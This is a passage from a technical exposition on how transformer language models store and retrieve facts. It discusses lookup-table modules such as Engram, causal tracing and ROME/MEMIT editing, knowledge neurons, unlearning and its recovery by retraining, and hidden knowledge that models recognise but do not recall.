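Earlier identification of names may be one reason that tables help, but results from the Qwen team show that it can't be the only one. The team put a table of the same size at different depths and averaged the scores on nine tests. The average was 45.4 without a table, 47.9 with one at layer 2, and 47.4 with one at layer 25. A table at layer 25 can't reduce the work of the first 24 layers, yet it gave most of the benefit of one at layer 2. In a 12-layer model, however, Cheng and colleagues found that the table helped most at layer 2 and less the deeper they put it.

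Another possible reason is that attention heads no longer have to combine neighbouring words and can do more with distant ones. Cheng and colleagues compared two models that had reached the same prediction error before further training on long texts. On a test of finding several items hidden in a long text, the Engram model scored 97.0 and the experts-only model scored 84.2.

### Switching the table off

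Cheng and colleagues then suppressed only the table's output in the trained Engram model. On tests of factual knowledge, the model kept 29% to 44% of its original score, with the lowest result on TriviaQA. On reading comprehension, where the supplied text contains the answer, it kept 81% to 93%. They conclude that the table is the model's "primary repository for parametric knowledge".

The Engram paper also warns that the test puts the model in a situation it never met in training. The Engram model keeps 29% of its TriviaQA score of 50.7, or about 15, whereas the experts-only model, which never had a table, scored 48.8. A transformer of this size can evidently learn most of these facts without a table. The Engram model either stored them in the table or came to depend on the table to reach them.

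Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Gate Decide*, did the same test on the two larger models by setting every row of their tables to zero:

| Test | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | With tables zeroed | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | With tables zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 52.39 | 15.63 | 39.55 | 26.65 |
| TriviaQA | 82.78 | 68.41 | 75.44 | 65.70 |
| NQ-open (questions from web searches) | 32.71 | 23.37 | 32.94 | 27.76 |
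| CMMLU (exam questions in Chinese) | 89.48 | 81.36 | 88.80 | 84.29 |

Without its lookup tables, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash lost 36.8 points on PopQA, about 70% of its score. Its answers were still well formed, but the facts in them were wrong. On TriviaQA, however, it kept 83% of its score, while the earlier Engram model kept 29%. The part of the network outside the tables is more than 20 times larger in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, so it has much more room for well-known facts. How much a model loses without its table depends on how training happened to divide the work between the table and the rest of that network.

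An experiment with images shows why a large drop in performance when a table is switched off is weak evidence of what the table contains. In *Does Engram Do Memory Retrieval in Autoregressive Image Generation?*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) added Engram to a model that generates a picture as a sequence of tokens. They measured quality by FID, which compares generated pictures with real ones and is lower for better pictures. Switching Engram off raised FID from 4.89 to 115, which means the pictures were ruined. They then trained the same design from scratch with a table of fixed random numbers, and FID was only 0.10 worse than with a learned table.

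A fixed table of random numbers can't store anything about pictures, but it gives each local pattern its own arbitrary vector, which the rest of the network can learn to use. Training the network with random numbers in the table did almost no harm, whereas replacing a learned table with random numbers after training made the model's predictions far worse. These results may not carry over to language, because a table for text has to distinguish rare names. But they show that a network can depend heavily on a module without having stored much in it.

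Chen and colleagues also ran a gentler test that gives better evidence of what the tables contain. They wanted to compress the tables, and in the most severe version they rounded each number to about one bit. The module still worked, but its rows were less exact, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash lost 3.9 points on PopQA. It lost 6.2 points on the quarter of questions with the least popular subjects and only 1.5 on the quarter with the most popular. For example, the model had correctly named Anthony Burgess as the author of the novel *The Pianoplayers*, but after the compression it named Ellen Gilchrist.

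They then tested the two uses of a row separately. The PopQA score didn't fall when only the gates came from the rounded table, but it fell by 4.0 points when only the values did, about as much as when both did. The errors therefore came from what the rows add to the stream, which is good evidence that the rows contain specific information about rare subjects. The result doesn't show that any row contains "Anthony Burgess", because the rows may only identify the novel well enough for later layers to supply its author.

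### The same row in different sentences

The gate determines how much of this information reaches the stream. In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash the residual stream has four parallel branches, each with its own gate. Chen and colleagues square the four gate values, add them up and call the sum the gate energy. The row for "a good" in the second module had a gate energy of 0.0456 in a sentence about the "key to a good holiday", and 0.0008, or 57 times less, in one that contained "there is a good and clear reason". The length of the vector a row adds to the stream depends on the square root of the gate energy, so the vector was about 7.5 times longer in the first sentence.

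Some of the difference comes from the table. The gate compares the stream with a key made from all the rows at that position, and the rows for "to a good" and "is a good" are different. The example is also fairly extreme, because it compares the highest and lowest of 288 uses of the row. For a typical row in the second module, a use at the 90th percentile had about four times the gate energy of one at the 10th. In the first module, the ratio was about two. Each row has a usual strength, which the context adjusts. Across several kinds of text, which row the model read explained 67% to 98% of the variation in the logarithm of gate energy.

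That usual strength tends to be greater for rare sequences. In the question about *The Pianoplayers*, the gate was 0.035 at "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 at the three tokens of "Pianoplayers". In a sample of 115 million tokens, the rows for "The" appeared about half a million times and those for the title at most 15 times. Across 4,000 PopQA questions, rows that appeared more than 1,000 times in the sample accounted for 32% of the first module's lookups of two-token sequences, but only 3.8% of those lookups' estimated effect on the stream.

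This differs from the original paper, in which Cheng and colleagues showed gates opening for stock phrases such as "By the way" as well as for names such as "Alexander the Great". Each token had eight gates, and they displayed only those with the clearest patterns. Their model was also much smaller. In the larger model, the table seems to matter most for names that rarely appeared in training.

A later design lets the context choose the row as well. *Lngram* (Zheng, Xia and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the stream by a learned matrix and keeps only the sign of each result. Every four signs form a code from 0 to 15, and the codes at two or three neighbouring positions together give the row number. For example, the results (0.3, −1.2, 0.8, −0.1) become 1, 0, 1, 0. The digits count as 1, 2, 4 and 8 in order, so the code is 5. If the last result rose just above zero, the code would become 13 and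 the module would read a different row.

In models with 2 billion parameters, this design scored 0.6 points higher than Engram on average over five tests, and 1.4 points higher than a model with experts only. Reading the table is still exact lookup, but the model now computes the address from everything that earlier layers have added to the stream. Two people called Michael Jordan could therefore lead to different rows, whereas in Engram they always lead to the same ones. The software can also no longer find the row numbers before the model runs.

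### Writing one fact into the table

The tables also allow a direct test of separability. Li (2026), in *User as Engram*, wrote facts about individual users into small Engram models with 178 million to 1.2 billion parameters. Suppose the fact is that a user's cardiologist is Dr. Elena Vasquez. The hash functions determine which rows, roughly sixteen in these models, are read at the end of the phrase that should trigger the answer. Li adjusts those rows, and no other weights, until the model gives the right name.

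In a test sentence, the residual stream changed at the trigger, from the Engram layer upward, and stayed exactly the same at every other position. Li compared this with LoRA, a common method that adds a small trained adjustment to a model's weight matrices. A LoRA trained on the same single fact changed the stream at every position and in every layer. With a set of facts for each user, LoRA raised the prediction error on unrelated text by an average of 1.78 bits per byte, compared with 0.00005 for the table.

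A fact written this way is addressable and separable, as the storage account requires, but its address is a particular sequence of tokens. If a question refers to the same fact in other words, the model retrieves different rows. For example, a description of a Chicago guard who wore number 23 would not retrieve the rows for "Michael Jordan". To answer indirect questions, Li had to train an additional LoRA, shared by all users, that taught the model to reason with the information in the rows. The method also fails if the fact is written into the wrong layer, so a row is useful only with the layers that have learned to use it.

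### What carries over to models without tables

Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory for Large Language Models*, classify Engram as explicit memory, a separate store with its own way of finding items. They leave the ordinary weights of a pretrained model out of their survey, although they agree that these weights encode knowledge. The dispute between storage and flow is about those weights, and the experiments with tables provide less evidence about them than they seem to.

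If a row of the table already supplies what the model needs at "Pianoplayers", training puts little pressure on the feed-forward layers to learn it too. Zeroing the table then leaves a network that never had to store those facts, which is a poor guide to one that had to store all of them in its ordinary weights. The experts-only model would be a better guide, but the comparison with Engram measured only its scores and the similarity of its layers, without testing for individual facts in its weights.

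The success of Engram also doesn't prove that ordinary transformers simulate a table. A table of squares can replace a circuit that multiplies a number by itself and give the same answers, but that doesn't mean the circuit contained a table. The layer comparison supports a narrower claim, that looking up a name can replace some of the computation that early layers otherwise do. It doesn't show whether the facts in those layers are separable.

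An engineer who wants to change a fact in an Engram table can use the words of the prompt to calculate which rows to edit. In an ordinary transformer, no formula gives the location of a fact, so she has to find the relevant weights by experiment and then check what else the edit changes.

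## Editing and deleting facts as a test of storage

If a transformer stores facts as separate items, an engineer should be able to find one and change it without affecting the others. Testing this means changing the weights. In the best-known experiments of this kind, Meng, Bau and colleagues (*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, 2022) looked for the part of the network that supplies a fact and then tried to rewrite the fact there.

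### Tracing a fact to a layer

Their method for finding a fact, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching that runs the model three times. GPT-2 XL, the 48-layer version, completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". The first run is normal, and the software saves every activation. In the second run, the researchers add random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle", and the probability of "Seattle" falls. The third run has the same noise, but they put back the saved vector at one position in one layer. The recovery measures how much that vector matters:

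indirect effect = P(Seattle, with noise and one vector restored) − P(Seattle, with noise)

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the stream at the last token of the name in layer 15 brought back 8.7 of those points. Restoring feed-forward outputs at that token brought back up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle feed-forward layers recall facts about the subject, and that attention later copies the result to the final position. They also conjectured that any of these layers could hold any fact equally well.

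### Writing a new fact into one matrix

To test this, they developed rank-one model editing, or ROME. Let k be the vector of intermediate numbers in a feed-forward layer at the last token of a name, and W the layer's second matrix, so that the layer outputs Wk. ROME treats the whole vector k as the key, whereas Geva and colleagues had given each neuron its own key. *MuEdit*, an editing method from November 2026, still starts from this interpretation.

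Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome takes three steps:

1. Average k over many short texts that end in "Eiffel Tower". This is the key.
2. Search for an output vector v that makes the model answer "Rome" when it replaces the layer's normal output, while hardly changing how the model continues "Eiffel Tower is a". This is the value.
3. Change the matrix so that the key returns the value:

new W = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

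The first bracket is the difference between the output the researchers want and the layer's current output. Multiplying the new matrix by k returns exactly v. C is a matrix calculated from the keys in a sample of Wikipedia text, and it limits how much the edit changes the layer's output for those keys.

An example with two landmarks shows what C does. In each output below, the first number stands for Paris and the second for Rome. The original matrix has rows (1, 0.5) and (0, 0).

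| | Eiffel Tower, key (1, 0) | Louvre, key (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Edit without C | (0, 1) | (0.4, 0.6) |
| Edit with C calculated from both keys | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |

If the edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome leaves out C, the uncentered covariance matrix of the layer's keys, it also shifts the layer's output for the Louvre most of the way to Rome, because the two landmarks' keys overlap. Including C keeps the Louvre in Paris. A real layer has to handle far more keys than it has dimensions, so C can only limit the damage to other facts.

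On the paper's website, Meng and colleagues show that the edit carries over to very different sentences. When asked how to get from Berlin to the Eiffel Tower, the edited model places the tower in Rome, and when asked what is nearby, it suggests sights in Rome. They use these results to distinguish knowing a fact from merely saying it.

The researchers also made 7,500 false edits to GPT-2 XL, one at a time. After editing, the model rated the new answer as more likely than the old one in 100% of cases with the original wording and 96.4% with paraphrases. For similar subjects that should have kept the old answer, it rated the old answer as more likely 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. When the researchers instead fine-tuned one layer on the new fact, it did so only 40.4% of the time.

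### What a successful edit proves

These results show that changing one matrix can control an answer across many phrasings with little effect on similar subjects. If the weights held only diffuse tendencies, we would expect the change to affect those subjects more. Garcia and colleagues count such editing studies as strong evidence that feed-forward layers store facts.

However, ROME never finds "Paris" in the matrix. The search in step 2 accepts any vector that makes the rest of the network answer "Rome", so it could succeed in a layer that had nothing to do with Paris. Suppose layer 10 supplies the tower's real location, and an engineer makes layer 17 write a strong "Rome" signal whenever the stream represents the tower. The model would answer "Rome" in every phrasing and still place the Louvre in Paris, but layer 10 would still hold the old fact. A successful edit therefore shows that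 an engineer can add a new association fairly cleanly. To show that the old one was a separable item in the same place, we also need evidence that the choice of place matters and that the old fact is gone.

### Where tracing points and where edits work

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether edits work better in the layers where tracing locates a fact, using 652 facts that GPT-J knew. For each fact, they compared how strongly tracing linked it to a layer with how well ROME edited it there. The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, the usual choice for this model, and close to zero in most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

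Part of the explanation may be that edit success varied little between layers. On average, ROME achieved over 96% of the possible increase in the new answer's probability at every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last. But they got similar results when they scored paraphrases and similar subjects, and when they used other editing methods. If an edit works almost anywhere, its success in one layer is weak evidence that the fact was stored there.

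Tracing agrees better with editing when its results are averaged over many facts. Meng and colleagues found that edits generalise best in the middle layers, roughly where the averaged tracing results point. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) similarly reports that most facts share the same best layer for editing, whatever they are about. This may reflect where it is easy to intervene in that network more than where each fact is stored. The average agreement also varies between models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares tracing with editing, layer by layer, in two models that fill in hidden words instead of writing from left to right. The correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA and 0.33 in Dream.

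Tracing can also place the same fact in different layers depending on the prompt's wording. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, traced GPT-2 XL's knowledge of where the Eiffel Tower is to layer 16 with "is in the middle of", to layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and to layer 20 with a third phrasing. A stored fact should not move eight layers when the wording changes, though they tried only a handful of prompts.

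Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit to one layer can override information that several other layers have supplied. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Hochman and colleagues, who found that a name has to pass through several layers, offer a different explanation. An edit at any of these layers could change the answer, even if the layer only prepares the name for a lookup elsewhere. They ran no edits to test this. One test would be to compare edits at layers that a fact's path uses with edits at layers that it skips.

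### Whether the old fact survives

Benz and colleagues also examined how editing a fact changes the residual stream. They edited layer 17 of GPT-2 XL to change Elon Musk's birthplace from South Africa to Germany. In the original model, the logit lens showed the first sign of South Africa at layer 39 ("Cape", probably for Cape Town), and "South" became the top-ranked token at layer 42. In the edited model, "Germany" was already the top-ranked token at layer 24. The edited model evidently reached the new answer by a different route from the one the original model took to the old answer.

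Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, tested on a larger scale whether the old facts survive. They used the matrices from 3,000 edits to train a single mask, a list of positions to set to zero in every edited matrix, and then applied it to 1,700 edits of other facts. In GPT-2 XL, zeroing 10% of the matrix made the original answer more probable than the new one in 82% of these cases. The figure was 79% for a small LLaMA model and 68% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

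The mask can't contain facts about subjects outside its training set, so the original answers must have survived elsewhere in the model. This isn't surprising, because ROME adds one term to one matrix, and anyone who knows the term can subtract it to recover the original model. The same mask reverses unrelated edits, which is more interesting because it suggests that the edits share a mechanism. When the researchers kept the mask in place during editing, ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%.

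Holmov and colleagues traced this mechanism to the strength of the edit. In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer pushed towards the new answer 35 times as strongly as normal, and attention in later layers amplified the push. Later feed-forward layers behaved much as before. They conclude that edits suppress the original fact without erasing it.

*The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) agrees that attention in the middle and late layers contributes most to promoting the new answer, but it reports that feed-forward layers help suppress the old one. Yao and colleagues had also found that attention heads carry ROME's new information from the edited layer to the last token. Attention carries ordinary facts to the last token too, so its involvement alone doesn't make an edit abnormal. The exaggerated signal and the survival of the old answer are better evidence that the edit hides the original fact.

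### The dispute over knowledge neurons

In 2022, Dai and colleagues proposed a strict version of the storage account, in which two to five "knowledge neurons" hold a fact and switching them off makes the model less likely to give it. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied the same search to grammar in BERT, looking for neurons that help the model choose between singular "this" or "that" and plural "these" or "those" before a noun.

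The search found one neuron for the singular and one for the plural, so grammar seemed as localised as facts. It found the same plural neuron for every pairing of a noun with "these" or "those". Switching that neuron off lowered the probability of other plural words such as "several", but also of "scattered", which merely tends to appear with plural nouns. Niu and colleagues take this as a sign that the neuron tracks which words occur together, not a rule of grammar.

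Changing these neurons rarely changed the model's choice. The largest effect was a drop in accuracy from 100% to 94.8% on one test. In earlier results on facts, neuron edits produced the intended answer between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and the test. A neuron can therefore affect a fact's probability without being where the model stores that fact.

They also found that ROME's edits depend on the prompt's wording. After an edit that changed Canada's capital to Rome, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but it still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". This is expected if recall works in only one direction, and Meng and colleagues had already noted that the two directions need separate edits. It is harder to explain why an edited model recommended a lawyer for "my toothache" but a dentist for its synonym, "my tooth pain".

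Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns" and not knowledge. But a pattern that links "toothache" to "dentist" is still a stored association, even if a philosopher would hesitate to call it knowledge. Their evidence is strong against the idea that the model stores a fact as one item and uses it to answer every suitable question, but weaker against storage in general, since the model could have separate associations for "toothache" and "tooth pain". An engineer who wanted to change the fact would then have to find both.

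### Facts that should follow from an edit

Changing one fact should also change the facts that depend on it and leave others alone. If a model is edited to give Prince a new brother, it should also list Prince as that brother's sibling, while Prince's mother should stay the same. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) built a test of thousands of edits, with questions about what should and shouldn't change. They counted only edits that had worked, and only questions for which the model had known the necessary facts beforehand. Average accuracy after editing was still only 38% to 66%, depending on the model, the method and the set of facts.

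These averages are for GPT-2 XL. MEMIT is a successor to ROME that spreads its changes over several layers and can edit many facts at once.

| What the question tests | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|
| A fact that follows logically, such as the brother's sibling | 26.5% | 29.0% |
| A fact about the new answer, such as the profession of Prince's sibling | 37.9% | 35.3% |
| The edited fact reached through another subject, such as the siblings of the founder of Prince's record label | 37.7% | 39.1% |
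| Another fact about the same subject that should stay the same, such as Prince's mother | 37.6% | 39.1% |

The first three rows are less of a problem for the storage account than they appear. If each fact is stored separately, changing one should leave the others unchanged, even those that logically should change with it, and an engineer would have to edit those too.

The last row is a serious problem for it, because facts that should have stayed the same often changed. A review of 200 failed answers from an edited LLaMA model also counts against it. The model gave the original answer in only 20.5% of cases, avoided answering in 45%, and gave a wrong or irrelevant answer in the rest.

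The flow account predicts this kind of spillover, but the editing method could also be responsible. If ROME writes an exaggerated signal at the name, as Holmov and colleagues found, that signal could interfere with everything else attention heads read there, even if the facts are separable. The damage is therefore stronger evidence that these tools don't edit cleanly than that facts aren't separable.

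Cohen and colleagues also left the weights unchanged and put the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that". On average, this scored 29 points higher than ROME in LLaMA. The model could evidently work out many of the fact's consequences when the fact was in the prompt. ROME's change to one association didn't let the model use the fact as widely.

Later work hasn't removed the difficulty. *ChainEdit* (2025) uses logical rules to extend edits to related facts, but still describes logical consequences as the most challenging category. *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (2026) uses a model with a separate memory divided into many small parts. For each fact, one part accounts for 93% to 98% of what the model reads. The model reads the same part when the fact is the second step of a two-step question, so editing that part can affect the answers to both one-step and two-step questions.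 According to the paper, whether edits carry over depends on having this kind of addressable memory. Ordinary transformers may use different weights for the two kinds of question.

### Many edits in one model

An engineer who maintains a model would need to make thousands of corrections, and each can disturb the earlier ones. Take edits made without C, and suppose that all keys have length 1. If two keys have a similarity of s, the later edit changes the output for the earlier key by

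s × (new value − old output for the later key)

With s = 0.03, a single later edit does little harm to the first correction. But if 1,000 later edits point in unrelated directions, their total disturbance is about √1000 × 0.03, or 0.95 times the size of one edit, which is enough to spoil that correction. The matrix C reduces this interference but can't remove it for every key.

Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) reported in *Model Editing at Scale Leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* that models edited repeatedly with ROME or MEMIT first lose earlier edits and other abilities slowly, then collapse. A single edit can also cause collapse. When Benz and colleagues used ROME to change China's location to Antarctica in GPT-2 XL, the model's perplexity rose fiftyfold. The denominator in the editing formula had gone far outside its normal range, which can happen when the subject is a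 single token at the start of the prompt. A corrected version of ROME fixes this particular fault.

Making many edits at once is easier than making them one after another, because the method can balance them against each other. Holmov and colleagues used MEMIT to change 1,000 facts at once, and the perplexity of GPT-2 XL rose only from 17.8 to 17.9. But the same mask technique reversed 74% of new edits, so the original facts had survived here too.

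By 2026, researchers were still developing methods for large collections of edits. *MuEdit*, for instance, addresses conflicts between edits from different subject areas. *Forgetting Is Not a Fix* (2026) examines a method by Kwon and colleagues that extracts a memory trace, or "engram" (unrelated to DeepSeek's tables), from ordinary weights. The model can then be edited by adding or subtracting the trace, as with the rose and the steak. But Kwon and colleagues tested only single edits and pairs, each time starting from the same reference model. *Forgetting Is Not a Fix* points out that such results can't show whether subtraction still works after a long series of changes.

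### Deleting a fact

Developers sometimes want a model to lose a fact entirely, for example because it is private or dangerous. They call this unlearning. Hase and colleagues tested whether knowing where a fact is stored helps more with erasing it than with replacing it. They changed weights to make the true answer as improbable as possible, and found that tracing was hardly more useful for this than for replacing facts. Across all their editing tasks, including erasure, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation in success.

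A low probability for the right answer also doesn't show that the information is gone from the model's weights. Suppose a model has learned the random birth dates of 100 people, and an unlearning method stops it from giving any of them. Developers then retrain it briefly on 50 of the dates and ask for the other 50. Because the dates are random, the model can't work out the second 50 from the first. If it now gives them correctly, they must still have been in its weights after unlearning.

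Deeb and Roger used this kind of test in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024). After unlearning, they retrained models on some of the facts and measured accuracy on others that the models could not have inferred from them. For information from the original training, this recovered 88% of the accuracy the models had before unlearning, so the methods had mostly made the facts harder to access.

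Leaving the material out of training has a more lasting effect. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered text on a hazardous area of biology out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models then withstood retraining on up to 300 million tokens about that subject. This was more than ten times as much as models protected by existing post-training methods could withstand. The filtered models did no worse on unrelated tasks. They could still use the missing information when someone supplied it in the prompt.

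The two studies test models in different ways. Retraining a model on the deleted subject can teach it the material again, so recovery after retraining doesn't prove that any of the original information survived. The difference in recovery time is more informative, because a model that still has the information only needs to regain access to it.

On the storage account, unlearning leaves a fact in place but blocks access to it. This explains why training on some facts can bring back others, if the same block covers them all. It also means that current methods have not isolated and removed individual facts, so the evidence for storage here does not show that facts can be cleanly separated. On the flow account, unlearning weakens a tendency and retraining strengthens it. This is plausible for general skills, but for arbitrary details the tendencies would have to be so specific that they would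 differ little from stored facts.

On both readings, a model can stop giving an answer and still contain it, though most claims to have removed knowledge assume otherwise. A model that refuses a question or answers it falsely can look from the outside like one that never learned the true answer. A stricter test retrains the treated model and compares it with a model of the same design that never trained on the material before. If the treated model recovers the facts much faster than the other learns them, or recovers any that the retraining text doesn't reveal, they were still in its weights.

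## Whether a model holds knowledge it is not currently using

A model may also answer wrongly when nobody has tried to delete the fact and its weights contain what it needs. From the outside, this looks just like ignorance. The storage account allows for such failures, since a model can store a fact and fail to retrieve it. The flow account makes it harder to say what the model has when it isn't producing the answer.

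### Answers that a model recognises but never gives

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tested whether models contain more facts than they express. They needed a measure of knowledge that would work for both a model's outputs and its internal activity, so they based it on ranking. For each question, they collected plausible answers, scored each one, and calculated

K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs of a right and a wrong answer

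External scores use only the probabilities the model assigns to tokens. The internal score comes from a linear classifier applied to the model's activations after the model has processed the question and a candidate answer. If the internal score gives a clearly higher K than every external score, the model has hidden knowledge by the paper's definition.

One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. These are the scores for Gemma 2 9B:

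| Candidate answer | Correct? | Probability of giving it | Probability of calling it true when asked | Internal classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | About 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | About 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | About 0 | About 0 | 0.002 |
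| K | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The model usually answers "BMW", yet the classifier puts both correct answers first.

The full study tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct one if the model hadn't produced it. The internal score beat every external score for all three models and all four kinds of fact, by 40% on average. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it.

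Some of those first places may be luck, especially where a model gave only a few different answers. The classifier is also separate from the model, and the information it reads from activations may not affect what the model writes. But the researchers trained the classifier on other facts, so its steady advantage is hard to explain unless the model's weights supply some information about the tested facts.

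Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, studied how this gap between recognition and recall develops. They trained eight open models on invented facts, for example that a substance called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. The models learned to judge whether such a statement was correct before they could supply the answer. Later training on unrelated facts damaged recall more than recognition.

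Davidson and colleagues then rewrote the training sentences with new answers. The models switched to the new answers when asked an open question, but accepted both the old and new answers when asked to check a statement. The old association had evidently survived, as it does after many edits. Accepting both answers isn't always a contradiction, since a disease can have two cures and nothing in the training text ruled out the first.

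### One fact, two requests

The models in these experiments might have failed to produce a fact because they had learned it poorly. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, ruled this out by training models in two stages, mostly using Pythia-410M, a small open model. In the first stage, one copy learned 1,000 facts about the capitals of fictional countries only as statements ("The capital of A is B."). Another copy learned the same facts as statements and in four other forms, such as "Capital of A: B." In the second stage, both copies were trained identically on 1,000 new capitals, all written as statements. The researchers then asked both copies for the new capitals in several ways.

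| Request | Statements only in stage one | Five forms in stage one |
|---|---|---|
| "The capital of X is" | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| "X's capital is" | 3.9% | 16.5% |
| "X capital:" | 0% | 22.7% |
| "The capital of X:" | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| "- Capital of X:" | 0% | 97.7% |

Both copies had learned the new facts about equally well, but only one could retrieve most of them after "- Capital of X:". Four times as much training in the second stage didn't help the other copy. The first stage apparently taught a way of responding to requests. Even when Jang and colleagues paired every country in that stage with the wrong capital, average accuracy on the last two requests in the table later rose from 1.2% to 68.1%.

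They traced the difference to the vector at the last position before the answer. Replacing this vector in the failing request with the one from "The capital of X is" raised accuracy from 0% to 96.3%. The reverse swap cut accuracy on the working request from 99.7% to 2.3%. A vector from a request about another country, or about a currency, worked almost as well.

The most informative test used the difference between prompts that don't mention capitals, such as "The value of X is" and "The value of X:". Adding this direction to the failing request raised accuracy from 0% to 92.1%. A single direction that works for hundreds of countries can't contain their capitals, so the associations must have been in the weights while the model was failing to answer.

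The added direction may well work by making a colon look like the word "is", which a defender of the flow account could argue only restores the cue for a narrow tendency. But that tendency would still be specific to each country and would remain intact while the request failed, which is most of what the storage account means by a stored fact.

The result may be weaker in models trained on more kinds of requests. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 60.3% of the list-style requests without a special first stage.

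### Missing facts and failed recall

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, estimated how often leading models fail in this way. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had encoded a fact, they gave it the article's text up to the answer and asked it to continue the text or answer a question about the fact. They counted the fact as encoded if the model was right more than half the time on either task. They counted it as known only if the model also passed four questions without the article, two in the direction of the original sentence and two in reverse.

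GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them without written reasoning, and 11% to 12% with it. Rare facts were harder to recall than to encode. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of the pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited fifth. Of the facts it had encoded, it recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones.

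The definitions exaggerate the gap between encoding and knowing, because a model needs to pass only one of two tasks to encode a fact but all four questions to know it. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each test would encode 99% of facts but know only 66%, even though the tests are equally hard. Real results are not independent, so the exaggeration is probably smaller. A sizeable gap still remains, since GPT-5 passed the two forward questions for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded.

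Besides prompting recall, the article's text may also help the model guess the answer. Calderon and colleagues chose answers that were hard to guess, but about a hundred words of context can still rule out many alternatives. The flow account would also predict that a fact might appear only when the surrounding text resembles the training text.

Calderon and colleagues found that reverse questions were harder for models than forward ones when the models had to supply the answer (the reversal curse), but no harder when they could choose from a list. They conclude that models have the association in both directions and fail only to recall it. A simpler explanation is that the models could be using the forward association in both cases. If the question asks which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club and the list includes Oasis, the model can start from "Oasis" and recall where the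 band first played. The same applies to *Inside-Out*, where the classifier reads activations that already include the candidate answer. Recognising an answer therefore doesn't show that the model could have reached it from the question.

### How written reasoning recovers facts

Written reasoning helped models designed for it recall 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly. It helped with only 5% to 20% of the facts they hadn't encoded. The improvement is surprising because a question about one fact has no steps to work through.

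Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) looked for the reason in *Thinking to Recall*. They used three models whose reasoning can be switched on and off, and counted how many of 2,000 questions each model answered correctly at least once in up to 100 attempts. Nearly all the questions needed only one fact. Reasoning raised the count for every model on both sets of questions, and nearly doubled it for Qwen3-32B on the harder set. The extra attempts matter because reasoning that only made likely answers more likely would help less as the number of attempts grew.

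The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. Single-attempt accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% with the filler on the harder set, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. A single copy of the sentence helped less, so the length matters as well as the switch to reasoning mode. On the harder set, filler stopped helping beyond about 2,000 tokens.

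The repeated sentence contains no facts, so the additional right answers must come from the weights. It also can't lengthen the chain of computation inside the network, because the researchers fixed its tokens in advance rather than letting the model generate them. It adds more positions at which the same layers can work in parallel.

Real reasoning still did better than filler of any length, so its content matters too. The researchers extracted the facts the model had mentioned while reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the model the remaining list with reasoning switched off. The list helped more than filler of similar length. For example, the model answered Jitari Malla when asked for the tenth king of Nepal, but correctly answered Birendra when given a list of the first nine. This resembles reciting the Pledge, where the earlier words cue the next.

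Because the model writes its own cues, false ones can also lead it to a wrong answer. When every fact in the reasoning was correct, the final answer was right 41.4% of the time on the harder set and 71.1% on the other. When at least one fact was wrong, the final answer was right 26.4% and 32.2% of the time. Hard questions could cause both kinds of error, but a gap remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared different attempts at the same question. This doesn't prove that the false fact caused the wrong answer, since poor access to the topic on one attempt could produce both.

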